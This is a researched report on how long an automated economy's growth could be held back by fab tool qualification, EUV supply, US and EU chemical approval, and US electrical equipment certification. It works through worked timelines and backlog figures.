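Installation alone can take months. The most advanced lithography tools use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it and rebuilds it at the customer's fab. Intel's first "High NA" tool, a newer type that prints finer detail, weighed more than 150 tonnes and arrived in Oregon in over 250 crates.

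The customer then runs acceptance tests to check that the tool meets its contract. For a later High NA model, the targets included 175 wafers an hour and an overlay accuracy of 0.7 nanometres (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). Overlay accuracy is how precisely the tool lines up one layer with the one below. If a layer is slightly out of place, a connection can miss the wire it should meet.

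A tool that passes these tests may still make bad chips, because each step affects later ones. Engineers therefore compare its results with those of tools already in production, which is called matching. Small losses add up over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips work. If each step ruins one in 10,000, the yield, or share of working chips, rises to 90%.

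For another copy of a familiar tool, matching on test wafers may take a few weeks. A new type of tool, or a significant change to the process, usually also requires finished chips for reliability tests. In a common test, engineers run 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at high temperature and allow no failures. Heat makes many kinds of wear happen faster, by a factor of

exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

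where E is the energy that sets off the wear, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times faster at 125°C than at 55°C. The 1,000 hours, or 42 days, then represent almost nine years of use. A test at 150°C would need only about 300 hours, but the extra heat might cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

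If all 231 chips survive, engineers can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail in the same conditions. Carmakers want far fewer failures than that, so they also rely on a stable process and expect notice before a supplier changes it. Their chip standard, AEC-Q100, adds tests such as repeated heating and cooling. Aerospace buyers may test for radiation damage, and the US military certifies production lines for some of its chips. These customers may take months to approve a change, but the supplier can often sell the same chips to less demanding buyers in the meantime.

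High NA lithography took about two years to go from installation to use in a product, without waiting for a regulator to approve its performance. Intel installed the first commercial system in 2024, and by September 2026 it was using High NA tools in volume production for some layers of one processor family, according to ASML (2026). By then, Intel and ASML had processed more than a million wafers, including those for testing and research.

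### Intel's "Copy Exactly!" method

Under a policy called "Copy Exactly!", a new Intel fab copies everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Even the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect on production. Intel introduced the policy after an earlier generation of chips, when its engineers made improvements whenever they moved a process to another factory. One factory start-up slipped by three months because of a reliability problem, and yields took about a year to catch up.

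STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a Stanford talk, describes factories with the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning and paint. The speaker recalls that when 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on the policy, he agreed but gave himself 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

Engineers check the copied fab at four levels, starting with inputs such as gases and temperatures, then the result of each step, small test structures, and finally the finished chips. If something does not match, they look for the cause rather than adjust another setting to compensate. Since nearly everything else is identical, there are few possible causes to check. Within a week, they traced one fault in the chips' metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe. New factories matched the original's yield from the first wafers, and Intel could move products between fabs with almost no requalification. Many customers also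 dropped or shortened their own checks of the new plants.

The method makes expansion faster but controls changes more tightly. Engineers can still improve the process if they introduce each change at all the fabs together. Suppliers are also restricted. According to WikiChip, a supplier submits the first example of a part for Intel's approval and may not modify the part after that. An automated economy could copy proven fabs as fast as it could build them, and keep one or more development fabs for trying new tools and processes.

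### Delays from paperwork and delays from physics

A wafer takes about 90 days to go through an advanced process, so engineers wait that long to learn how a change affects finished chips. EUV exposure takes up only 16 minutes of this time, assuming 20 exposures at 75 wafers an hour. The wafer spends the rest in other exposures, coating, etching, heating, cleaning and measurement, and in queues between machines.

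The 90 days are therefore only partly a physical limit. A fab with spare machines has shorter queues, and engineers can send urgent wafers to the front. One assumption in Binder's model is that automation could cut production cycles to about a third, which would bring the time for a wafer down to about 30 days. Engineers can also test a few steps in isolation within days, but they may miss problems that appear only in a finished chip.

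Suppose a fab wants to adopt a new etch recipe. It runs a first batch of wafers and finds that the recipe damages a later layer. It tests a correction on a second batch, then confirms the result on production tools with a third. The chips then go through the 42-day stress test, and reports and customer sign-off take another 30 days.

| Case | Wafer cycles | Stress test | Reports and sign-off | Total days |
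|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three full cycles | 270 | 42 | 30 | 342 |
| No paperwork | 270 | 42 | 0 | 312 |
| Simulation replaces two cycles | 90 | 42 | 30 | 162 |
| Simulation and no paperwork | 90 | 42 | 0 | 132 |
| The same, with 30-day wafers | 30 | 42 | 0 | 72 |

Removing all the paperwork saves only 9% of the time. Better simulation could save more than half by predicting the damage and finding the correction before anyone processed a wafer. Simulation could not safely replace the last cycle, because its builders can only model the causes they know about and might miss something like a cooling hose. The fab would still need real chips for the stress test.

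The fab would keep using the old recipe in production for those 342 days and could test many other changes at the same time. Long wafer cycles therefore mainly slow improvements that depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Whether chips would limit the growth loop

Binder's estimate that output could double roughly every year led to a dispute about chips in the comments on the first part of the series. One reader thought doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of all capital, and that firms could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more. In response, a commenter questioned whether even enormous spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough, and suggested that the shortage might appear around the fourth doubling instead of the first.

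Long construction times for fabs would slow growth more if fabs and their tools made up a larger share of all capital. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview that fabs take two to three years to build, while data centres take less than one. He also named clean rooms as the main constraint on fabs in 2026 and 2027, according to Longport's account of the interview. Using the formula for a delay at one link, a three-year wait for fabs and their tools would reduce growth from 0.8 to 0.74 a year if they made up 1% of all capital, and to 0.63 if they made up 5%. Both results assume that firms can order fabs three years ahead, for an economy that will by then be about seven to nine times larger.

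The supply of EUV tools might make that impossible. Patel estimated that ASML could make about 70 a year, rising to a little over 100 by 2030. The number in use would grow from 250–300 to about 700, doubling every three to four years. ASML's plans have since become more ambitious. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. At 30% a year, production would double in about 2.6 years, still much more slowly than the economy in Binder's model. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML now expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years and is looking for ways to expand further.

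How soon this would limit the growth loop depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Patel calculates that making the chips for one gigawatt of data centres takes about 2 million EUV exposures, or a year's work for about 3.5 tools. If all 700 tools made only AI chips, the fabs could supply about 200 gigawatts a year. Binder's central assumption is that a 12-kilowatt server can replace about 130 workers, so one gigawatt would replace about 11 million. At that rate, 200 gigawatts would replace about 2 billion workers, more than ten times the US workforce. An automated economy that started at the current size of the US economy could therefore double three times before it needed more than a year's production of chips, which roughly fits the suggestion about the fourth doubling.

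Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000. If each AI worker needed 100 times as much computing power as Binder assumes, a year's chip production would replace only about 22 million workers, and the supply of chips could limit growth from the start. Binder accepts that very high computing needs could seriously slow growth, but expects falling costs to solve the problem soon.

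Older types of chip would relieve part of the shortage. Motor controllers, sensors and power electronics do not need EUV, so fabs can make most of the chips inside a robot or machine tool without it. AI chips are harder to replace. Patel doubts that firms could simply return to 7-nanometre chips, which can be made without EUV, because they have less computing power and lose time passing data to one another. He cites a roughly 20-fold difference between two generations of Nvidia chips on some tasks. But those generations use similar manufacturing processes, so much of the gap comes from design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to chips made with older processes. Patel also thinks firms might use the older fabs if computing became valuable enough.

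Binder's other calculations do not rule out a chip shortage. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* identifies energy as the slowest critical industry to expand, but it uses only 71 industries, so its averages could hide a shortage of one kind of lithography tool. Binder acknowledged this possibility in the discussion.

Patel attributes the slow growth in EUV production mainly to cautious suppliers and a lack of specialists. He thinks Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, probably has fewer than 1,000 people on this work. If AI and robots could do those jobs, the shortage would disappear, and rapid growth in orders would give suppliers a reason to expand. Suppliers would still have to build the precision machinery that makes the mirrors and light sources, and assemble and test every tool.

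## New materials: chemical approval in the United States and the EU

A chipmaker can try a new etch tool without any authority checking that it works, but the gas it uses may need government review if nobody has sold that gas before. In the United States, a firm must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical for commercial use, then wait for a decision that often takes more than a year. The European Union requires more safety data at higher tonnages, and lets production start soon after the firm submits the data. Most new alloys need neither the US notice nor the EU data, and factories can multiply without new chemicals.

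### What counts as a new substance

The United States treats a substance as new if it is not among the about 86,000 entries in the inventory that EPA keeps under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, requires each firm that makes or imports a substance to register it, whether the substance is old or new. Both laws apply to individual substances, so they do not cover many things that an engineer would call a new material.

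| Material | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New molecule or salt | Notice to EPA, unless exempt | Registration from one tonne a year |
| Alloy of known metals | No notice, because it counts as a mixture | Registration of the metals, not the alloy |
| New blend of known chemicals | No notice | No separate registration |
| New polymer | Often exempt, on the maker's own assessment | Exempt, but its building blocks are not |
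| Nanoscale form of a known substance | Usually not new, though EPA may want a report | Extra data in the registration |
| Finished article, such as a motor | No notice | None, unless it is meant to release a substance |

Some cases are borderline. EPA treats carbon nanotubes as new substances because their atoms are arranged differently than in graphite. Many battery cathodes are mixed metal oxides, which also count as substances, so a new cathode may need a notice even though a new steel does not.

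### The US premanufacture notice

A firm must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making or importing the substance. The notice describes the chemical, the planned volume and uses, and how workers or the environment might be exposed. The firm must include any test data it has, but the law sets no standard list of tests to run before filing. EPA staff estimate the hazards, often by comparing the substance with similar chemicals, and then estimate the likely exposure.

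Until 2016, a firm could start producing a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days after receiving notice. Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, says in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (2026) that the agency formally assessed only about 20% of new chemicals under the old law. Some of the rest looked safe on a quick review, while for others the 90 days ended before EPA knew enough. Congress amended the law in 2016 so that EPA must make a finding on every notice before the chemical can enter the market.

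If EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the firm can go ahead. If the chemical may present such a risk, or EPA lacks the information to judge, the agency must issue an order. The order might require gloves, limit releases to water or set a deadline for tests. EPA can also forbid production until the tests are done, or ban the chemical.

EPA rarely refuses a new chemical outright. Its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* cover 2,267 cases completed between June 2016 and April 2025. The agency allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions, allowed 1,001 with restrictions, and blocked 23, at least until further testing. A court later struck down nine of those 23 decisions. Firms withdrew the other 466 notices, sometimes because they disliked EPA's proposed conditions.

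Three exemptions matter most for new materials:

- Research: a firm can make small quantities for research under expert supervision without telling EPA.
- Low volume: a firm that makes no more than 10,000 kg a year can apply for a 30-day review. The exemption covers only that firm and the uses it described.
- Polymers: a maker can decide for itself that a polymer meets EPA's criteria, and report it after production starts.

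Engineers can invent and test a new molecule freely, but they need EPA's consent to use it in production unless it is an exempt polymer.

### Review times and the backlog

EPA misses the 90-day deadline in most cases. The law allows an extension to 180 days, and the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. An applicant has little reason to refuse, because it cannot sell the chemical without a decision. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a tracker from the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives 571 submissions for 1 June, a total that probably includes exemption applications.

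A rough estimate of the waiting time is the number of pending cases divided by the number completed each year. EPA had 427 notices pending in April 2025 and had completed 216 in the previous fiscal year, which suggests a wait of about two years. In 2025, it made 89 decisions and firms withdrew 27 notices. At that slower pace, the 453 cases would take almost four years. EPA doesn't control all of the wait, because about a third of the notices in April 2025 were waiting for the applicant to supply information or sign an order.

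Former EPA officials disagree about the cause. Freedhoff blames a lack of money and staff, and says the part of the office that runs TSCA has lost about 40 of its roughly 360 people. Engler, a former EPA chemist who now advises chemical companies, blames the agency's reading of the law. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), he says that EPA restricts nearly every chemical with more than a low hazard, even when it predicts no risk under its own worst-case assumptions, and that negotiating those restrictions can take months.

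EPA decisions rose from 101 in 2023 to 144 in 2024, then fell in 2025 as staff left. These figures, from Engler's own table, weaken his argument that a budget increase in 2023 made no substantial difference. But EPA made 293 decisions in 2019, so money is probably not the whole explanation.

Restrictions can also deter customers from buying a chemical that EPA has allowed. Engler says that a firm without records to prove compliance can face fines of nearly $50,000 a day, so many buyers choose an older chemical. This risk would matter less to an automated plant, which could record every valve movement at almost no cost.

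### Registration in the EU

REACH does not require a firm to register a substance if it makes or imports less than one tonne of it a year. Above that, each higher tonnage band adds to the data required for the band below.

| Tonnes a year | Main data added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, irritation and allergy, mutations in bacteria, acute toxicity, effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 | 28-day animal study, screening for effects on reproduction, fish toxicity, a written safety assessment |
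| 100 | 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term effects on water life |
| 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and development, sometimes a cancer study |

The firm first asks the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone else has registered the substance, so that the firms can share data from animal tests. After the firm submits its file, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete, but does not decide at this point whether the chemical is safe. The firm can start production if it hears no objection. ECHA later examines at least a fifth of the files in each tonnage band and can demand more tests.

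The delay therefore comes mostly from the tests. A 28-day study can take several months because the laboratory also has to prepare the doses, examine the animals and write the report. For many of the longer studies in the two highest bands, the firm only has to submit a testing plan, and it can produce the chemical while ECHA considers the plan. Registration is closer to self-declaration with an initial check than to the American review.

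A firm developing a product or process can also use larger quantities for five years without registration if it notifies ECHA and limits the work to itself and listed customers. Chemicals that exist only briefly inside a reactor are exempt. Intermediates that a firm isolates and then converts into another chemical need much less data if the firm keeps them strictly contained.

REACH's stronger powers, authorisation and restriction, take years to impose, so they rarely apply to a newly invented molecule at first, unless it belongs to a group that is already restricted. Authorisation bans listed substances of very high concern after a set date unless a firm gets permission for a particular use. Restriction limits or bans a substance across the EU.

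The gap between the two systems is widest for chemicals used in small amounts. According to an industry report cited by US senator Cramer (2026), a new chip chemical can need up to 15 years of testing in the United States, while Europe and Asia grant approvals in under three months. The 15-year figure is an extreme case from firms that want the law changed. The three-month figure is plausible for Europe, where a chemical used at 500 kg a year would need no registration.

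### An AI-designed steel and an AI-designed salt

If an AI system designs a stronger steel from iron, carbon, manganese and a little vanadium, the steel itself needs no chemical notice or registration in the US or the EU. All four ingredients are on the US chemical inventory, and in the EU the mill can buy them from suppliers who have registered them. The mill could sell the first batch for machine frames the same week, but separate rules on materials may keep the steel out of buildings and pressure vessels for some time.

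Suppose the system designs a lithium salt for battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge between a battery's electrodes. The salt is a new substance because its negative ion is a molecule that nobody has sold before. A lithium-ion battery needs very roughly an eighth of a kilogram of salt per kilowatt-hour, which gives the following amounts.

| Stage | Salt per year | United States | European Union |
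|---|---|---|---|
| Test cells | 10 kg | Research exemption | Below the threshold |
| Pilot line, 72 MWh | 9 tonnes | Low-volume exemption, 30 days on paper | Registration with the basic data |
| Factory, 40 GWh | 5,000 tonnes | Full notice, probably more than a year | Registration in the highest band, with some tests after production starts |

The low-volume exemption would cover enough salt for about 1,300 electric cars a year, so engineers could learn a lot from real use before the full review ended. But the exemption might not be available, because many battery salts contain fluorine and EPA no longer accepts low-volume applications for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Whether the salt counted as a PFAS would depend on its structure and on which definition the regulator used.

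The firm could file the full notice as soon as the test cells worked, and build the factory during the review. If EPA was late, the factory could open with the salt that batteries already use and switch to the new one after the review. The firm could also make the cells abroad and import them. Sealed batteries generally count as finished articles, so an importer would need no US notice for the salt inside them. The US rule would then delay domestic production of the salt more than its use.

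### AI proposals and the regulators' capacity

AI systems propose materials far faster than laboratories can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Two materials chemists examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, instead designs crystals with a chosen property. A partner laboratory made one of its designs, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. Neither project announced that it had made a new material by the tonne.

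By comparison, firms filed 40,151 premanufacture notices in the 37 years to June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. In fiscal 2024, EPA received 192 notices of all kinds and 242 applications for exemptions, and firms reported that they had begun making or importing 124 new substances. At its 2024 pace, EPA would need well over a thousand years to review GNoME's stable crystals alone, but a crystal that exists only in a database needs no review. For now, the slow steps are making a candidate, showing that it is useful and finding a cheap way to produce it.

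Robot laboratories could change that. If they made 10,000 new substances a year and 5% were worth selling, firms would file 500 notices a year, more than twice as many as EPA completed in fiscal 2024. The queue would grow by almost 300 notices a year unless the agency hired people or automated its work. Faster tests would also help, since a test on cells can avoid the weeks of dosing that an animal study needs. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA added 13 methods to its list of alternatives to animal testing in June 2026.

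### Whether the growth loop needs new substances

Binder's basic model uses the production methods of 2017, so it needs no new molecules, and a new substance could only make its economy grow faster. If batteries made up 5% of all capital and a new salt made them 10% cheaper, growth would rise from 0.8 to about 0.804 a year. Waiting two years for the salt would leave the economy less than 1% smaller than it would have been without the delay, though the loss would be larger for a much better material.

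Chips depend more on unusual chemicals. Bertrand, testifying for the American Chemistry Council, said that making a single chip takes more than 500 specialised chemicals. A copy of an existing fab can use the same ones, although its suppliers may reach volume limits. The council describes the low-volume exemption as the usual route for the light-sensitive coatings and etching chemicals that fabs use. If a firm makes 2 tonnes of such a chemical a year and demand grows at 0.8, it will reach the exemption's 10-tonne cap in two years and need a full review to make more. The review also takes about two years, so the firm would have to file almost immediately. Under REACH, the same growth would move a chemical into the next tonnage band about every three years, and each new band would require more tests.

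A ban on an established chemical could do more damage than a slow review of a new one. In 2023, five European countries proposed a broad restriction on PFAS, which chipmakers use in several manufacturing steps. If a ban did not exempt those uses, fabs would have to find substitutes, some of them new molecules, and qualify each one before relying on it.

### PFAS and the health case for review

PFAS are an example of chemicals that spread before anyone had studied them properly. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in West Virginia from the 1950s. PFOA was already on the market when TSCA passed, so EPA added it to the inventory without a safety review. It barely breaks down in nature, and it reached the drinking water of tens of thousands of people. A panel of scientists later found a probable link between PFOA and kidney and testicular cancer. In 2024, EPA limited PFOA in drinking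 water to four parts per trillion.

Manufacturers' own assurances would not have prevented this. Opening remarks at a March hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) cited testimony that PFAS makers knew of the health risks and suppressed the information for decades. Customers and courts cannot correct a manufacturer in time when its chemical causes cancer twenty years later, whereas a badly guarded lathe injures its operator at once and an inspector can see why.

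Review does not always catch harmful chemicals. GenX, a substitute for PFOA, went through EPA's process and entered production under a 2009 order. In 2017, people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that it was in their drinking water. One speaker at a House hearing cited GenX as a supposedly safer alternative that turned out to be dangerous, according to a transcript from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

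Fast growth makes late discovery of a chemical's harm much worse. GenX was in production for eight years before the public heard about it. If its use had grown at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, it would have multiplied about 600-fold in that time, and more than half of all releases would have occurred in the last eleven months. Many of EPA's conditions are meant to protect factory workers. Robots would remove most of the danger to them, but not the danger to people who drink the water downstream.

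This argument supports careful review of persistent and slow-acting chemicals more than it supports the current queue. Engler accepts that EPA should guard against invisible hazards such as reproductive harm, but he objects to spending reviewers' time on irritants and flammable liquids, which companies already know how to handle. Sorting chemicals this way could speed up review without losing much protection, if EPA had enough data to sort them correctly.

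### Priority for data centres and chips, and the state of reform

Since September 2025, EPA has offered faster review of new chemicals used in data centres and their components, though it must still make a finding on each one. To qualify, an applicant must show concrete steps towards a project and a "tangible relationship" with someone planning it, according to Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026) reports that EPA had accepted only one chemical for priority review by 20 February 2026.

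EPA allowed two recent chip chemicals fairly quickly, receiving the notices after the start of October 2025 and clearing both by mid-August 2026. Both are photoacid generators, which release acid where light strikes a wafer's coating so that the pattern can be developed. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, explain that the makers may start production but must submit test results by set deadlines to continue. Two campaign groups have asked a federal appeals court to review the decisions. The chemicals appear to be PFAS, though EPA redacted much of the record, and a lawyer for the groups says the agency admitted it does not know what dose would be lethal (Perkins 2026, in the Guardian). Testing after approval shortens the wait but brings back some of the risk that the 2016 law was meant to remove.

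Congress considered wider changes in 2026. A Senate draft would have extended EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The draft would also have sorted chemicals into tiers and let EPA restrict a chemical only if it was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. Freedhoff supported standard methods for similar chemicals but warned that when data are lacking, and caution matters most, EPA could struggle to meet the new test.

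Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached and extended the fees only until 11 December 2026. Aidala (2026) writes in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but is unlikely to change much else. Democrats will control both chambers from January. If the fees lapse, EPA will have less money to work through the queue.

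The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025, but missed that date after its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis in September. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to any revision. REACH has no special route for data-centre or chip chemicals, although its one-tonne threshold already exempts many of the chemicals that fabs use in small amounts.

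## Solar modules, inverters and switchgear: listing by test laboratories

A European firm can sell a new solar module on its own declaration, much as it can with a lathe. In the United States, most buyers need a module that a private test laboratory has examined and listed. Getting a module listed usually takes several months. The same difference applies to much of the growth loop's other electrical equipment, including inverters, which turn the direct current from solar modules into alternating current, and the switchgear and transformers that distribute power inside a factory.

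### Who asks for a listing

The National Electrical Code is a model code that the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises every three years. It has legal force only where a state, county or city adopts it. Washington State has adopted the 2026 edition, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules* (2026). Other places still use older editions.

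Under the code, equipment is acceptable only if the local authority approves it. Inspectors cannot test an inverter where it is installed, so they look for a laboratory's mark. The code explicitly requires that solar modules and inverters either be listed or carry a label from an engineer who has evaluated them on site.

OSHA separately requires approval by a recognised laboratory for 39 types of product, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and this requirement also affects robots. It applies to employers, so a manufacturer may lawfully sell an unlisted switchboard, but few American factories could lawfully use it. The European CE mark does not satisfy the requirement. OSHA's rule would not apply to a factory without employees, though the local inspector would still have to approve its wiring.

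| Equipment | Main US standards | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | UL 61730 | Shock and fire hazards after heat, damp and mechanical stress |
| Inverters | UL 1741 with IEEE 1547 | Shock and fire hazards, and behaviour during grid faults |
| Panelboards and switchboards | UL 67 and UL 891 | Overheating and short circuits |
| Low-voltage switchgear | UL 1558 | Survival of very large fault currents |
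| Industrial control panels | UL 508A | Correct choice and wiring of components |
| Dry-type transformers | UL 1561 and UL 1562 | Winding temperature and insulation |

UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, writes standards that its competitors can also test to. But until 1988, OSHA's rules named or implied only UL and Factory Mutual as certifiers, and other laboratories complained that they were losing business.

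### A new module in the test chamber

Suppose a manufacturer develops a module with a cheaper plastic backsheet, the layer that insulates the rear. It sends the laboratory perhaps 20 modules, enough for the safety tests and the performance tests that most buyers also want. The laboratory measures the modules, divides them into groups, and runs different tests on each group at the same time.

One group of modules goes through 200 cycles between −40°C and 85°C. The cells, glass and solder expand by different amounts, which can break electrical joints. The temperature may change by no more than 100°C an hour and must stay at each extreme for at least ten minutes, so each cycle takes at least 2 hours 50 minutes and all 200 take about 24 days.

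Another group of modules spends 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, at 85°C and 85% humidity. This "damp heat" test drives moisture in through the backsheet and edges, and the moisture can corrode metal and weaken the glue. A further sequence of damp, ultraviolet light and freezing takes about as long.

The laboratory then soaks the modules and measures how well they still insulate. The resistance in megohms multiplied by the area in square metres must be at least 40, so a 2.6-square-metre module needs about 15 megohms. At 1,500 volts, that module would leak at most about 0.1 milliamps, too little for a person to feel.

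If the modules pass, the laboratory inspects the factory and publishes the listing. Its inspectors then return, often four times a year, to check that the factory still builds the modules as tested. A manufacturer that changes the backsheet, glue or cells must repeat the tests the change could affect. A new backsheet usually requires repeating the damp-heat test, while a new frame may need only mechanical tests.

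Laboratories quote prices privately, but a full test programme for a module costs roughly $50,000 to $150,000 and takes roughly three to six months. The table compares illustrative schedules for an order that goes smoothly and for one in which AI handles the paperwork and no sample waits for a free test chamber.

| Step | Days now | Days without waiting or paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and delivery of samples | 21 | 3 |
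| First measurements | 7 | 2 |
| Damp heat, with the other tests alongside | 42 | 42 |
| Final measurements and report | 21 | 3 |
| Factory inspection | 14 | 0 (done during the tests) |
| Total | 105 | 50 |

The manufacturer could therefore save about half the time but little more. A hotter chamber would age the module faster, but the standard fixes the test conditions. Extra heat can also give misleading results, as it can in chipmakers' 1,000-hour test.

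This is a one-off delay. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the economy would grow by about a quarter in 105 days, and it could keep installing older modules in the meantime. The manufacturer can also keep learning by testing samples in its own chambers, and can start work on the next design before the laboratory finishes with the last one.

### Electrical tests are quicker

An inverter spends less time in a climate chamber than a solar module does. Laboratory engineers connect it to an artificial grid and change the voltage and frequency. Under IEEE 1547, which covers equipment on local distribution grids, the inverter must stay connected through brief disturbances. But if its section of the grid loses its normal supply, the inverter must stop feeding that section within two seconds, because line workers might assume that the wires are dead.

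Each of these tests lasts seconds or minutes, but there are a great many. Much of the delay comes from setting up equipment, correcting software and repeating failed tests, all of which AI could speed up. A later change to the inverter's software may need another evaluation if it affects safety or grid behaviour, so frequent updates are harder than for the planning software in a fenced robot.

Control panels can be certified even faster. Under UL 508A, a laboratory can authorise a panel shop to apply the mark to its own custom designs if the shop uses approved components and follows set rules for wiring and short-circuit strength. Inspectors visit the shop periodically but do not test every new design. Under this arrangement, an automated factory could produce a different panel for every machine.

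### Self-declaration in Europe and compulsory certificates in China

The EU's Low Voltage Directive covers equipment between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current, or 75 and 1,500 volts of direct current. That range includes most solar modules, inverters and factory panels. The manufacturer declares conformity itself, as it does for most machinery. Unlike the machinery rules, the directive never requires a notified body, even for a design that follows no harmonised standard.

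A European manufacturer that wants the presumption of conformity must meet the standard, including its 1,000-hour damp heat test, but it can run the test itself. It can also forgo the presumption, justify another way of meeting the legal requirements, and sell sooner. Even if an inverter can be sold on self-declaration, network operators can ask for proof that it meets their technical rules before connecting it to the grid, and Germany generally expects a certificate from an accredited body.

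China requires CCC (China Compulsory Certification) for many low-voltage products, such as circuit breakers and switchgear assemblies. A designated laboratory tests the product, and inspectors visit the factory. Solar modules and large inverters have traditionally not needed CCC, but buyers commonly ask for voluntary certificates.

### How many chambers a faster economy would need

Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 new module designs a year. Each design puts two samples through damp heat for 42 days, two through thermal cycling for 30 days at a realistic pace, and two through the remaining damp and freezing tests for 18 days. The chamber time per design is

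2 × (42 + 30 + 18) = 180 module-days

A walk-in chamber that holds ten modules and runs 300 days a year provides 3,000 module-days, enough for about 17 designs. To test 1,000 designs a year, the laboratories would need 60 chambers, which would cost $15 million at an assumed $250,000 each. Ten thousand designs a year would need 600 chambers and $150 million, a small sum for an industry that builds power plants.

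The number of designs also need not grow as fast as output, because a factory can build a million copies of one design under a single listing. Extra copies require more factory inspections but no more time in test chambers.

Staff could be harder to find than test chambers, because the work needs engineers who know the standards. AI could analyse the results and write the reports, and robots could move the samples, but the recognised laboratory would still be responsible for the decision. eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires the laboratory to be independent of the manufacturers whose products it certifies, so a robot company could not simply set up a recognised laboratory to list its own robots.

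### The queue to become a recognised laboratory

Private laboratories can expand quickly, but a public authority, OSHA, recognises each one only for particular standards and sites. OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024) puts the number of recognised organisations at 21. OSHA expects about three new applicants a year and says it usually rejects two of them before an assessment. At one new laboratory a year, the number would take about two decades to double.

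An applicant must show that it has the equipment, trained staff, independence and complaint procedures that the rule requires. OSHA staff review the application and normally visit the laboratory. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments for at least 30 days and publishes a final decision. Recognition lasts five years. For a foreign laboratory, OSHA also considers whether the applicant's government gives American laboratories similar access.

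Recent decisions have taken years.

| Laboratory | What it wanted to add | Applied | Granted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET (Japan) | First recognition, for inverters | August 2018 | July 2025 | 83 |
| Intertek | One standard, for energy storage | February 2021 | August 2025 | 54 |
| UL | A site in Madrid | October 2023 | May 2026 | 31 |
| UL | A site in Michigan | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 |
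| TÜV Rheinland | One standard | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 |
| FM Approvals | One standard | June 2024 | March 2026 | 21 |
| Nemko | Three standards | July 2024 | February 2026 | 19 |

Most of that time passed before OSHA published anything. JET wanted to test to only one standard, UL 1741, yet OSHA staff did not visit until May 2024, almost six years after it applied, according to OSHA's *Japan Electrical Safety & Environment Technology Laboratories* (2025). OSHA recognized JET on 24 July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Japan’s JET Lab Joins OSHA’s Official Safety-Testing Club* (2025). Nemko needed no visit, but OSHA still took 17 months to publish its preliminary finding, which then received no comments (Department of Labor, 2026). OSHA took 21 months to reach the same stage with TÜV Rheinland, also without a visit.

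Some applicants contributed to their own delays. OSHA's *FM Approvals LLC* (2026) records that FM first asked for six standards and dropped five of them a year later. OSHA found faults at UL's Michigan site that UL had to correct. Its inspectors also found faults at the Madrid site, a renewable-energy laboratory. PolicyRisk's *OSHA Adds One More Lab to Its Official List* says the laboratory joined the programme on 22 May 2026.

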